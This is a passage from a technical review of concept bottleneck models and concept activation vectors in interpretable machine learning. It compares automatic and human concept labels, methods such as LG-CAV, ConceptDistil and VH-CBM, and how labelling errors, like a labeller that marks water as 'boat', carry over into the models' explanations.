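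| CelebA (faces) | 40.0 / 91.3 | 27.4 / 17.5 | 73.2 / 99.9 |

VLG-CBM ranked images better on five of the six data sets, but label-free CBM located concepts better on all six. The location test is generous, because a concept counts as correctly located if a 90-by-90-pixel window around the strongest evidence touches the right region. The test also counts a concept as a miss if the model has dropped it from its list, which may partly explain VLG-CBM's low scores.

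Jeon and colleagues improve how well the predictor locates concepts in an image, without using human-drawn regions. They cut each image into patches and use CLIP to score every patch against every concept. Each concept has a prototype, a vector that training moves towards the network's features for patches showing that concept. CLIP's scores determine which prototypes are candidates for a patch, so that the "striped wing" prototype does not come to represent grass. An additional loss penalises the concept predictor when the patches that influence its score for a concept differ from those that resemble the concept's prototype. On three of four data sets, the concepts behind this model's decisions were present in the image more often than those behind the compared methods' decisions, as judged by GPT-4o. On the fourth, which covers car models, VLG-CBM's concepts were present more often but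 were located much less accurately.

Yan and colleagues change the concept score itself. Their model computes a value for the concept at each position in the image and averages these values to get the score, so a user can see how much each position contributed. Three additional losses use the outlined regions:

- The features inside a region must match the correct concept better than the other concepts.
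- The evidence must be positive inside the region and low outside it.
- Disturbing the region must lower the concept score more than disturbing another part of the same object.

Removing all three losses lowered the share of correctly located concepts by 35 to 81 percentage points but barely changed the mean average precision, so a developer who checks only how well the model predicts which concepts are present would miss the difference. The model still located concepts better than every competing method on all six data sets when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and regions.

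### Changing the concept list after training

Adding a concept normally requires further training because the final classifier has no weights for it. In *Explain via Any Concept*, Tan et al. (2024) identified this as a limitation of earlier CBMs that take their concepts from language models, since users cannot freely change the concept list.

*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed weights with a hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights. The hypernetwork takes a concept's CLIP text vector and returns one weight per class. If the developer adds "amber throat" to the list, the hypernetwork computes that concept's weights from the phrase alone. Another step sets most weights to zero to keep explanations short.

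Du and colleagues tested this by replacing the entire list with one from DeepSeek-V3, a language model. Without further training, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes such as cats and ships. It fell from 80.6% to 51.7% on ImageNet and from 80.5% to 23.1% on CUB. Similar phrases have similar text vectors and so receive similar weights, which is probably too crude when two bird species in CUB differ only in the shade of the throat. The model therefore still needs retraining for a new list, but Du and colleagues report that one further pass through the training data adapts it. They advise caution with specialised data.

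### LG-CAV: finding a concept in an existing network

An ordinary CAV needs example images of its concept. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM's scores instead. The inputs are the network to be explained, a description of the concept and a pool of about 1,000 unlabelled probe images. The developer selects the probe images that CLIP scores highest and lowest for the concept, which worked better than selecting them at random.

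Let *a(x)* be the network's activations on a probe image and *v* the CAV. Training adjusts only *v*, to minimise the average over the probe images of

( cos(v, a(x)) − s(x) )²,

where *s(x)* is CLIP's score for the concept after rescaling. The result is a direction in the network's own activation space, which a developer can use in the TCAV test like any other CAV.

The rescaling is essential. Cosine similarities in CLIP and in the network can have quite different ranges, and *v* might be unable to match the raw scores however well it represented the concept. Huang and colleagues estimate the network's typical range by comparing the activations of pairs of probe images. They then shift and stretch CLIP's scores to the same mean and standard deviation:

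s(x) = μ_net + σ_net · (CLIP score − μ_CLIP) / σ_CLIP.

The test covered 468 visual concepts, with equal numbers of positive and negative images, so guessing would achieve 50%. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, ordinary CAVs detected the concepts with 68.9% accuracy. CAVs trained with the raw CLIP scores did slightly worse, at 67.2%, but rescaling the scores raised accuracy to 74.9%. Averaging several wordings of each description and giving more weight to stable probe images raised it further, to 77.5%.

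These results are weaker evidence for training without labels than the method's description suggests. In this test, Huang and colleagues also gave each CAV ten positive and ten negative labelled images, and used the positive ones in weighting the probe images. The comparison therefore shows that CLIP's scores help when a developer has very few labels. In a separate experiment, they trained CAVs from text alone, but mainly to fine-tune classifiers, so the main result was classification accuracy.

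Huang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and the direction that raises the score of a related class. For ResNet-18, the average rose from about 0.06 to 0.25. They count this as an improvement, but the similarity would also rise if a "stripes" CAV had drifted towards "zebra".

### ConceptDistil: imitating a model from its scores

LG-CAV needs access to a neural network's activations to find a direction in them. Many companies use models without activations for tabular data, such as LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) explains such a model with a surrogate, a second model that learns to predict both the concepts and the first model's score. The surrogate needs only the inputs, the scores and concept labels.

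Bento and colleagues worked with about 5.5 million online payments and obtained the labels as follows:

1. Fraud analysts labelled 2,643 payments with concepts such as "suspicious email" and "good customer history".
2. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, learned the concepts from 1,934 of these payments. Bento and colleagues call them "concept teachers".
3. The teachers assigned concept probabilities to 460,000 payments that the company's earlier fraud system had found hard to judge.
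4. The surrogate trained on those probabilities.

The teachers could also use the company's fraud rules and the analysts' later decisions. The surrogate has to work without this information because it is not available when a payment arrives.

One part of the surrogate predicts a probability *c_k(x)* for each concept *k*. A second part looks at the payment and assigns each concept a weight *α_k(x)*. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the surrogate's fraud score is

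ŝ(x) = Σ α_k(x) c_k(x).

An analyst sees which concepts are present and how much each one contributes to the score. Training minimises

L = λ L_imitation + (1 − λ) L_concepts,

where *L_imitation* compares the surrogate's score with the original model's, *L_concepts* compares the concept probabilities with the teachers' labels, and both are cross-entropies. A larger λ favours imitation. Among about 400 models with different settings, those with λ near 0.5 tended to offer the best compromise.

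Bento and colleagues measure imitation by fidelity, which is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two scores. They measure concept prediction by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over concepts, on 506 payments that analysts labelled. For each concept, the AUC is the probability that a random payment with the concept scores higher than a random payment without it.

| Training | LightGBM: fidelity / AUC | Neural network: fidelity / AUC |
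|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 91.43% / 76.43% | 97.10% / 77.16% |
| Together, but imitation cannot change the concepts | 87.20% / 76.28% | 95.26% / 77.58% |
| Two stages | 88.07% / 78.12% | 94.73% / 78.12% |
| Separate model for each task | 93.31% / 78.12% | 98.44% / 78.12% |

When both parts train together, the imitation loss can change the concept probabilities. Suppose LightGBM gives a payment a high score because of an unusual delivery route, which is not on the concept list. The surrogate can reduce its imitation error by raising the probability of "suspicious email", even if the email address is ordinary. Training in two stages prevents this because the concept part learns only from the concept labels and then stays fixed. The second stage can change only the weights, so it has fewer ways to match the original score, and fidelity falls by 2 to 3 percentage points.

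The loss of fidelity is well established, since Bento and colleagues measured it on about 107,000 payments. The benefit to the concepts is less certain, because with only 506 test payments, a difference of one or two points in AUC could be chance. Some of the difference may also come from choosing training settings that suit both tasks at once. In the second row of the table, the imitation loss could not alter the concept part, yet the AUC for LightGBM was as low as with ordinary joint training. Two-stage training is still the safer choice if analysts will act on the concepts, because it rules out one known source of error.

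The surrogate seems to do more than reproduce its teachers' errors. A concept model trained on the teachers' labels reached an AUC of 78.12%, compared with 75.72% for the teachers, even though it had less information about each payment. Bento and colleagues attribute the gain to the much larger training set.

A high fidelity value can make a surrogate look better than it is. A value of 91.43% means the surrogate's score is off by 0.086 on average, enough to move a borderline payment across a decision threshold. Fidelity also depends on how widely the original model's scores vary. If they all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, a surrogate that always gave 0.5 would have a fidelity of at least 90% without explaining anything. A developer should therefore compare the surrogate's fidelity with that of a constant score, and count how often the surrogate and the original model would make different decisions.

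The formula for *ŝ(x)* allows no negative weights, so "good customer history" can never appear as a reason against fraud. The weights also depend on the whole payment, so two payments with identical concept probabilities can receive different scores. Part of what the surrogate has learned about fraud may therefore be in the weights, where an analyst cannot see it.

### Building concepts in or attaching them

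Attaching an explanation makes sense when a model is already in use and replacing it would reduce accuracy. In Bento and colleagues' fraud data, LightGBM caught 68.3% of the fraud and a model with built-in concepts caught 60.6% when each wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate payments. If the existing model is a neural network whose activations the developer can read, LG-CAV is more direct because it examines the network itself. ConceptDistil suits models that reveal only their scores, but its explanations describe the surrogate rather than the original model.

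Building concepts into the classifier is better when people need to change its output by correcting concepts, because correcting a concept in ConceptDistil changes only the surrogate's score. The loss in accuracy can also be small, as it was for label-free CBM on CUB. But the new classifier needs its own evaluation before it replaces the old one, even if both use the same frozen network.

The quality of the automatic labels matters in both cases. In a CBM, a badly learned concept can change the decision. An explanation attached to a decision does not change it, but a fraud analyst who trusts a false "suspicious email" explanation may still block an honest customer.

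## Adding a small number of human labels

Experts can rarely label more than a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, too few to train a large network from scratch. A developer can still use their labels to correct a concept predictor already trained on automatic labels. The developer can also apply the experts' labels to similar unlabelled inputs.

### Fine-tuning on gold labels

A predictor can reproduce its automatic labels well and still disagree with experts. Balayan and colleagues trained a network on their rule-labelled payments. Its AUC averaged 0.84 over 12 concepts on later rule-labelled payments, but 0.54, barely better than chance, on 561 payments labelled by fraud analysts. The AUC for "Suspicious items" was 0.29, so payments with the concept usually received lower scores than payments without it.

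Further training on about 1,000 payments with analysts' labels raised the average to 0.61 and "suspicious items" to 0.71. But scores for four of the 12 concepts fell, including "suspicious customer", which dropped from 0.46 to 0.36. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the three analysts understood some concepts differently. The analysts were only about 60% accurate in a preliminary exercise, so even their labels may have contained many errors.

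In 2021, Belém and colleagues compared several ways of combining the two kinds of label. Their network is a CBM with 14 concepts, and its training balances a fraud loss against a concept loss. They trained it in three ways:

- The baseline used only the 842 payments with gold concept labels.
- Two-stage training began with about 4.8 million payments whose concept labels came from the company's fraud rules. Belém and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on the 842 gold payments, or on batches that mixed gold and rule labels. They recommend freezing the hidden layers at this point so that the network does not forget how to detect fraud.
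- Hybrid training mixed the labels from the start, with gold labels for 10% of each batch.

The researchers measured the share of fraud that each model caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate payments, and the mean average precision (mAP) of the concept scores. The best baseline model caught only about 15% of the fraud, although a few baseline models had an mAP above 50%. Models pre-trained on rule labels generally caught more than half of the fraud, but their mAP was mostly between 20% and 30%, probably because the rule labels overlapped little with the analysts' labels.

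Fine-tuning recovered much of the lost concept quality while fraud detection stayed at about the same level. With mixed batches, the mAP was between 28% and 40% for one group of models and between 45% and 60% for a second group with more gold labels per batch. Fine-tuning on gold labels alone gave the best compromise between concept quality and fraud detection. Hybrid training from scratch gave better concepts than pre-training alone, but did worse on both tasks than fine-tuning.

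Belém and colleagues report relative improvements over the baseline of 9.26% for the concepts and 417.8% for fraud detection. For example, an increase in mAP from 54% to 59% is a 9.26% improvement, and an increase in fraud recall from 15% to about 78% is a 417.8% improvement.

The second figure looks so large mainly because the baseline was weak. All 4.8 million payments had reliable fraud labels, but the baseline learned to detect fraud from only 842 of them. A fairer baseline would have used all the fraud labels and the 842 gold concept labels, leaving out only the rule labels. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the rule labels contributed, because the hidden layers may have learned most of what they needed from the fraud labels alone. The concept gain is also uncertain because Belém and colleagues used only two random seeds and had fewer than 500 gold payments left for choosing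 and testing models.

Fine-tuning on gold labels is still a sensible default when a company already has rule labels. ConceptDistil's teachers instead learned from gold labels first and then labelled a larger set.

### Spreading gold labels to similar images

*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimates missing concept labels without an outside labeller. All the images have class labels, but only a few also have gold concept labels. For each remaining image, the method finds the most similar images with gold labels and averages their concept labels. Training then uses this average, called a pseudo-label, as the image's concept label.

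An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Each neighbour's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its distance. Suppose the three nearest gold images are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first two show a yellow belly. The inverse distances are 10, 5 and 5, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The pseudo-label for "yellow belly" is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

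This number doesn't indicate where the belly is, so the predictor could learn to predict it from the background. Hu and colleagues therefore compute a second label from the image itself. They compare the model's vector for each concept with the image features at every position to produce a heatmap, then average the heatmap and apply a threshold to get the label. They train the model with the usual class loss, a concept loss on the gold images, and an alignment loss that penalises disagreement between the two labels.

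With gold labels for 10% of the CUB images, or three per species, the model predicted 90.9% of concept labels correctly. A concept embedding model trained on the neighbours' labels without the heatmap step reached 84.0%, and one trained on every gold label reached 96.4%. With only one labelled image per species, the first model still reached 89.0%.

As with other rare concepts, plain accuracy overstates these results, since always answering "absent" would score about 80% on CUB. When Hu and colleagues removed the heatmap labels, accuracy on CUB fell from 90.9% to 80.6%, barely above that baseline. When they removed the neighbours' labels instead, it was 91.0%. On CUB, nearly all the benefit therefore seems to come from the heatmap labels, although Hu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of label are indispensable. The neighbours' labels helped more on a set of skin lesions, where accuracy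 was 73.7% with them and 70.1% without.

### A Gaussian process for each concept

VH-CBM (vision-plus-human-guided CBM), published by Debole and colleagues in May 2026, also relies on similar images but tracks how much evidence they provide. For each concept, it applies a separate Gaussian process to vectors from an existing image model. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value at a new point from known values nearby and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

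The similarity between two images with vectors *z* and *z′* is the kernel

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where α sets the scale of the scores and ρ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. For a simplified example, let α = ρ = 1 and place the images on a line. Image A, at position 0, shows a yellow belly and has the value +1. Image B, at position 3, does not and has the value −1. A new image at position 1 has these similarities:

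- To A: exp(−1²/2) = 0.61
- To B: exp(−2²/2) = 0.14

A and B are so far apart that their similarity, 0.01, hardly affects the result. If the labels contain no noise, the new image's score is about 0.61 × 1 + 0.14 × (−1) = 0.47, so the concept is probably present. The variance falls from 1, its value without any evidence, to about 1 − 0.61² − 0.14² = 0.61. An image more than 4 units from both A and B has a similarity below 0.001 to each, so its score is almost 0 and its variance almost 1. From these values, the user can tell that the labelled images provide almost no evidence about it.

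The full model learns α and ρ from the gold labels, converts the scores to probabilities and makes the values of a concept such as colour compete with each other. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the concept scores.

Debole and colleagues started with 40 annotated images and added 60 at a time. On CUB, with just the first 40 images, less than 1% of the training set, VH-CBM predicted concepts about 11% better than the next best method and 32% better than CLIP's raw scores. The table shows the results with 340 annotated images. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for "present" and the F1 for "absent", so a model that always answers "absent" scores below 0.5. The VH-CBM column gives the results with vectors from CLIP and then from DINOv3, an image model trained without text.

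| Data set (share annotated) | Label-free CBM / VLG-CBM | CBM, same share of human labels | VH-CBM | CBM, all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (0.71%) | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA (1.4%) | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions (4.8%) | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB (7.0%) | 0.48 / 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.86 |

On Shapes3D, a few hundred human labels were far more useful than automatic labels for the whole training set. The methods that relied on a VLM did worst on the skin lesions, where they were no better than always answering "absent". But the "concepts" in that data set are seven types of lesion, so this result may not apply to visible features such as an irregular border.

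VH-CBM's probabilities were also much better calibrated. When a well-calibrated predictor gives images an 80% probability of showing a concept, about 80% of them show it. Debole and colleagues sort the images by predicted probability, keep a running total of the differences between outcomes and probabilities, and report the range of that total divided by the number of images. If a model gives 90% to each of 100 images and only 60 show the concept, the error is about 0.3. VH-CBM's error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four data sets, compared with 0.14 to 0.42 for the two VLM-based methods in the table and 0.32 to 0.41 even for the CBM with all human labels.

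Despite its name, VH-CBM learns concepts from human labels alone. It uses the VLM's image vectors but not the VLM's judgement of whether a concept is present. Good image vectors may therefore explain much of its success, and a simpler method can use them too. Debole and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the same vectors with the same number of labels. When both methods used randomly chosen labels, VH-CBM was clearly better in only four of the eight combinations of data set and image model. The linear classifier is probably the better method to try first. VH-CBM's Gaussian process is most useful when people need to know how far to trust each concept score, because the linear classifiers were badly calibrated on CelebA and CUB.

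### When similar inputs have different concepts

Spreading labels works only if inputs that lie close together have the same concepts. A male and a female Wilson's warbler on similar branches may have nearly identical vectors, so the male's "black crown" label will probably spread to the female.

The risk is greatest for small details. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports that CLIP responds more to an image's overall category than to descriptions of its parts. *CLAY* (2026) notes that CLIP favours large objects, and that a method that uses its vectors may be unable to recover attributes they do not encode. The label "yellow belly" may therefore spread correctly to neighbouring images while "thin eye ring" does not.

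*PRIME* (2023) tested the assumption on CelebA and CUB. An image shared clearly fewer attributes with its nearest neighbours in CLIP's space than with the images whose attributes were most like its own, so neighbours can differ in ways that people would notice. The comparison is demanding because the second group has the most similar attributes by definition, and it does not measure how much better CLIP's neighbours are than random images.

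The problem is worse when the vectors come from a network trained on the wrong kind of image. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Hu and colleagues' method on ultrasound scans of the placenta. The method finds neighbours with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. With gold labels for 10% of the scans, its concept accuracy was 73.8%, below the 77.5% of a plain CBM. On breast ultrasound, its accuracy was 71.4%, above the plain CBM's 68.2%, so poor neighbours do not always cancel out the benefit.

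Yang and colleagues find neighbours with the network they are training, so the vectors adapt to ultrasound. They also let related concepts share information. Together, these changes raised accuracy on the placenta scans to 81.6%, and either one alone raised it above 80%.

Results on CUB can hide this weakness because all images of a species usually share the same labels, so a neighbour only has to belong to the right species. These results probably overstate how well labels spread when each image has its own labels.

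The developer can use the gold labels to test whether a concept's labels should be spread. For each concept, the developer hides one gold image's label at a time, predicts it from the nearest other gold images, and compares the prediction with the hidden label. If the neighbours predict a concept no better than its overall frequency does, the developer should not spread its labels.

### How many labels to buy

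The amount of labelling work depends on the number of concepts as well as the number of images. The 340 CUB images in the VH-CBM experiment had 112 concepts each, so they required about 38,000 judgements. At five seconds per judgement, that is more than 50 hours of work. Experts may be slower, and the developer has to keep some of the labels out of training to test the result.

Yang and colleagues measured how concept AUC changes with the number of gold labels, using about 470 placenta training scans with 45 concepts. The AUC was 52.7% when 1% of the scans had gold labels, 64.4% with 10%, 67.1% with 20%, 71.3% with 60% and 71.5% with all of them. Going from 1% to 10% brought more than half of the total gain. Labelling 1% was almost useless because that was only about five scans, but this would not have been visible from the concept accuracy, which was 70.2%.

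For rare concepts, the number of positive examples matters more than the number of images. If 2% of images show a concept, a random sample of 340 will contain only about seven positive examples. This is too few to learn from if the concept's appearance varies, even when the sample contains plenty of examples of other concepts.

*Full or Weak annotations?* (2023), which studies how to outline objects in images, notes that the best way to divide a budget between cheap and expensive labels depends on the data and is not known in advance. A developer can therefore buy gold labels in batches, retrain after each batch and measure every concept on the held-out labels. Once a concept stops improving, the developer can spend the remaining budget on the others.

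Task accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop adding labels. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) randomly removed 70% of the human concept labels on CUB, and the species accuracy of an ordinary CBM fell only from 67.5% to 65.3%. A developer who looked only at species accuracy might conclude that most of the labels were unnecessary, even if the concept predictions had become worse.

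### Which labels to buy first

In active learning, the current model helps choose which labels to request next. The developer can request all the concepts for a few images or single concepts on many images, and *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes using the model's uncertainty to guide the selection in either case. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) and *ReCAP* (2026) address the separate problem of what to ask a person while the model is making a prediction for a particular input.

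Spreading the labels over more images can help even without active learning. Park compared 10% of the labels on CIFAR-100, scattered over all images, with complete labels for 10% of the images. An ordinary CBM with yes/no concepts was 60.3% accurate with scattered labels and 53.7% with complete ones. Park's own model, which learns which concepts tend to occur together, was about equally accurate with either. The labels came from CLIP, so the comparison doesn't account for the human effort each approach would take. A fraud analyst who has spent several minutes on a payment can judge the other 13 concepts in little extra time, while someone checking photographs for yellow bellies can move quickly from one to the next.

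Choosing the most uncertain concepts for humans to label seems to help only slightly. For each new batch on CelebA, Debole and colleagues drew 95 random images with 39 concepts each and requested the 2,340 labels about which the Gaussian processes were least certain, as many as it would take to label 60 images completely. With CLIP vectors, selecting by uncertainty raised the final F1 by one to three points over random selection across the four data sets. With DINOv3 vectors, it made no difference on CUB and lowered F1 by two to four points on the other three.

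A model can be uncertain because it has seen too few examples or because the case is unclear to everyone, and more labels help mainly with the first problem. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, therefore used expected information gain. It considers many plausible versions of the model and favours labels on which they confidently disagree:

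gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. If every version gives a concept a probability of 50%, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If half the versions give 95% and the other half 5%, the average is still 50%, but each version has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The gain is then 0.71 bits, because a label would show which half is right.

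Laguna and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, using ten concepts such as "truthfulness" and "readability". Choosing labels by expected information gain improved concept accuracy faster than choosing them at random, while choosing the most uncertain labels barely helped. Accuracy in predicting preferences was similar for every strategy. GPT-4o, not people, supplied the concept labels, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when annotators disagree.

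Active selection is probably most valuable for rare concepts. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) found that it helped more when positive examples were harder to find, and that searching near known positives usually improved learning. Automatic labels can help find positives even if they are too poor to train on. An expert can check the images the labeller scores highest for a concept, which should yield far more positives than a random sample. The expert still needs to check some random images, because the labeller may consistently miss one form of the concept.

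Selective labelling leaves most image-concept pairs unchecked. As with automatic labels, an unchecked concept should count as unknown, not absent. De Santis and colleagues use a separate code for these pairs.

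## How labelling errors pass into the explanations

If an automatic labeller makes the same mistake consistently, a concept predictor trained on its labels can learn the mistake as part of the concept. Occasional random mistakes are less likely to be learned because thousands of correct labels can outweigh them. Debole and colleagues give the example of a face model that wrongly reports a necktie and uses it to tell men from women, so its explanation is false even though its output may well be right.

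### The gradient condition

Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out which errors do harm when the concept predictor is linear and the network underneath it stays frozen. For an image *x* and one concept, let *a(x)* be the network's activations, *c(x)* the true label (1 for present, 0 for absent), *c̃(x)* the automatic label and *ĉ(x)* the predictor's score. With a squared-error loss, or with cross-entropy and a sigmoid, the gradient of the loss for one image is proportional to

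(ĉ(x) − c̃(x)) · a(x).

It has one entry per activation, which determines how training changes that activation's weight. Training on the automatic labels ends when these gradients average zero over all the images. The same weights are also the best ones for the true concept only if the gradient computed with the true labels is zero too. That gradient splits into two parts:

average of (ĉ − c) · a = average of (ĉ − c̃) · a + average of (c̃ − c) · a.

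The first part is zero because training has finished. The second part is the average of the label error times the activation, and it does not depend on the predictor. It is zero if the labels are perfect or if their errors are unrelated to every activation.

The derivation assumes that training reaches the minimum without any penalty on the weights. It does not strictly cover label-free CBM, whose cubed similarity is a different kind of loss, or predictors with a non-linear step. It also does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the activations.

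### Boats and water

Schmalwasser and colleagues mention a VLM that labels an image as containing a boat whenever it detects water. Suppose we have four images and the network has two useful activations, one that equals 1 when the image contains water and one that equals 1 when it contains a hull.

| Image | True label | Automatic label | Error | Error × water | Error × hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
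| Boat on water | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty water | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Empty land | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat on a trailer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The mean error is zero because the labeller marks half of the images as "boat" and half of the images do show one. A developer who checked only how often it answers "boat" would therefore find nothing wrong. But the error times the water activation averages 0.25, so the true loss would fall if the predictor relied less on water. The error times the hull activation averages −0.25, so the true loss would also fall if the predictor relied more on hulls. Training on the automatic labels makes neither change, because a weight of 1 on water and 0 on the hull reproduces those labels perfectly. The predictor learns to answer "boat" when the image shows water.

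To measure this on real data, Schmalwasser and colleagues compute the absolute correlation between a concept's label errors and each activation across the images. In the example, it is 0.71 for both activations. They consider a concept at risk when its errors are large and correlate with the activations.

A small correlation can be misleading. Suppose that 49% of the images show a boat on water, 49% show empty land, 1% show a boat on land, and 1% show water without a boat. The labeller is 98% accurate, and the correlation between its errors and the water activation is only 0.14. The predictor still learns to detect only water, so it would miss every boat in a boatyard.

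The measure also needs gold labels, because errors can only be computed against the right answers. A correlation does not depend on averages, so it does not reveal a labeller that simply answers "present" too often.

### Does random noise cancel?

Suppose a labeller flips each label with probability *p*, whatever the image shows. An image with the concept then receives the label 1 with probability 1 − p, and an image without it receives the label 1 with probability p. For a true label *c*, the expected automatic label is

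p + (1 − 2p)c.

With a flip rate of p = 0.25, the average label is 0.75 for images with boats and 0.25 for all others. Given enough images like the four above, a predictor with a squared-error loss learns an offset of 0.25, a weight of 0.5 on the hull and no weight on water. A threshold of 0.5 then correctly separates images with boats from those without, as it does for any flip rate below one half.

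However, the probabilities are wrong, since even an obvious boat gets only 75%. If the developer has an estimate of *p* from an audit, they can correct the score by subtracting *p* and dividing the result by 1 − 2*p*.

Random flips therefore do not cancel completely. Their average error is −0.25 for boats and +0.25 for other images, so the product of the error and the hull activation averages −0.125. The gradient condition fails, although the predictor relies on the right feature and makes the right decisions. The condition is stricter than a developer needs if only the ranking matters.

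Unequal error rates are more troublesome. If a labeller misses 60% of boats at random and never reports one falsely, the expected label is 0.4 for a boat and 0 otherwise. Ranking inputs by expected label still puts every boat above every other input, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects every boat. A few gold labels are enough to find a better threshold.

All of this assumes that the predictor has enough data to average over and cannot memorise individual labels. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a less favourable case by fine-tuning an entire image network on randomly flipped concept labels. On the CUB birds, flipping 40% of the labels lowered concept accuracy from 96.5% to 85.4%, not far above the roughly 80% a model would get by always answering "absent". Species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. On AwA2, a larger collection of animal photographs,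 the same noise lowered concept accuracy only from 78.5% to 75.3%, and species accuracy from 86.5% to 41.9%.

The noise affected some concepts far more than others. With 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% for the concepts affected more than average and 98.6% for the rest. Rare concepts are probably the most vulnerable. If 5% of images show a concept and 40% of its labels flip, only about 7% of the images labelled "present" show it. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the output were all among the worst affected, which helps to explain why species accuracy fell so much further than concept accuracy.

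Noise also affected the explanations through the final classifier, which Park and colleagues trained on the flipped labels too. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" lost most of its weight and irrelevant concepts gained influence. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained with 40% noise identified 53.1% of the birds, compared with 99.8% for the one trained on clean labels.

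Consistent labelling errors can help task accuracy. Park and colleagues also asked ChatGPT which of the CUB concepts each species has, and report 21.8% agreement with the human labels. This figure presumably measures overlap between positive labels, since plain agreement that low would be far worse than guessing. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of the birds. A wrong label can help to identify a species if every bird of that species shares it, so task accuracy may not reveal the errors that make an explanation false.

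### An experiment with known concepts

To see how errors pass from labels to predictors, a researcher needs images whose concepts are known with certainty. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) created such a data set, Elements, in *Explaining Explainability*. A program draws simple objects on a plain background and controls each one's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position. Classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangle", so a network must use the right properties to classify accurately. An image usually contains several objects, so stripes somewhere in it do not establish that the triangle is striped.

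The data set can also reveal errors that labelling does not cause. In one version, Nicolson and colleagues allowed only triangles to be red. TCAV then indicated that "red" made the class "striped triangle" more likely, although the class does not depend on colour and the network recognised all 2,374 striped-triangle images in the test set. The CAV for "red" had become more similar to the CAV for "triangle". Even with perfect labels, a CAV can therefore mix two properties that often occur together.

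Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small network on Elements images with several objects, froze it, and built CBMs that sort single objects into 36 classes, such as "red striped square". They trained the concept predictors on four sets of labels. One set contained the true labels with 25% random noise, and the others came from CLIP, DINOv3 (used with a text encoder) and Grounding DINO. They used the Grounding DINO labels for a VLG-CBM and the other three sets for label-free CBMs.

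Each CBM had a final classifier trained on the predicted concept scores. For comparison, the researchers applied an oracle classifier, a fixed rule that maps true concepts to classes. It assigns "red striped square" when the concepts are "red", "striped" and "square". If the "red" score responds to something other than red, a trained classifier can learn to compensate, but the oracle classifier can't, because its fixed rule treats the score as a measure of red.

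| Training labels | Match with training labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% random noise | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Task accuracy with the trained classifier is nearly perfect in every row, so it is as uninformative here as in Tapli and colleagues' random-string test.

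How well a predictor matches its own training labels is also a poor guide to its accuracy. The predictor trained on true labels with noise added matched only 75% of them, as a correct predictor should when 25% are wrong. The DINOv3 predictor matched its training labels best but was right on only about 58% of the concepts.

Grounding DINO has 85% concept accuracy but an oracle accuracy barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. Both are possible because each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of these properties, a predictor that always predicted "absent" would be at least 70% accurate but could not identify any object. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble detecting other concepts, so its predictor probably missed many that were present. The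 CLIP and DINOv3 predictors may have the reverse problem. Their scores have no natural cut-off, so many could fall on the wrong side of the threshold even when the right colour or shape scored highest.

The error correlations would not have predicted these results. Averaged over concepts, they were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion, yet it did far worse than the other two with the oracle classifier. The correlations help identify concepts with systematic errors, but differences this small are a poor reason to choose one labeller over another.

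### Why an accurate predictor can have the wrong direction

Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared each predictor's weights with a reference direction trained on true labels. The average cosine similarity was between 0.02 and 0.05 for all four sets of labels. It was 0.02 for the predictor with 98% concept accuracy, so this measure could not distinguish a good predictor from a bad one.

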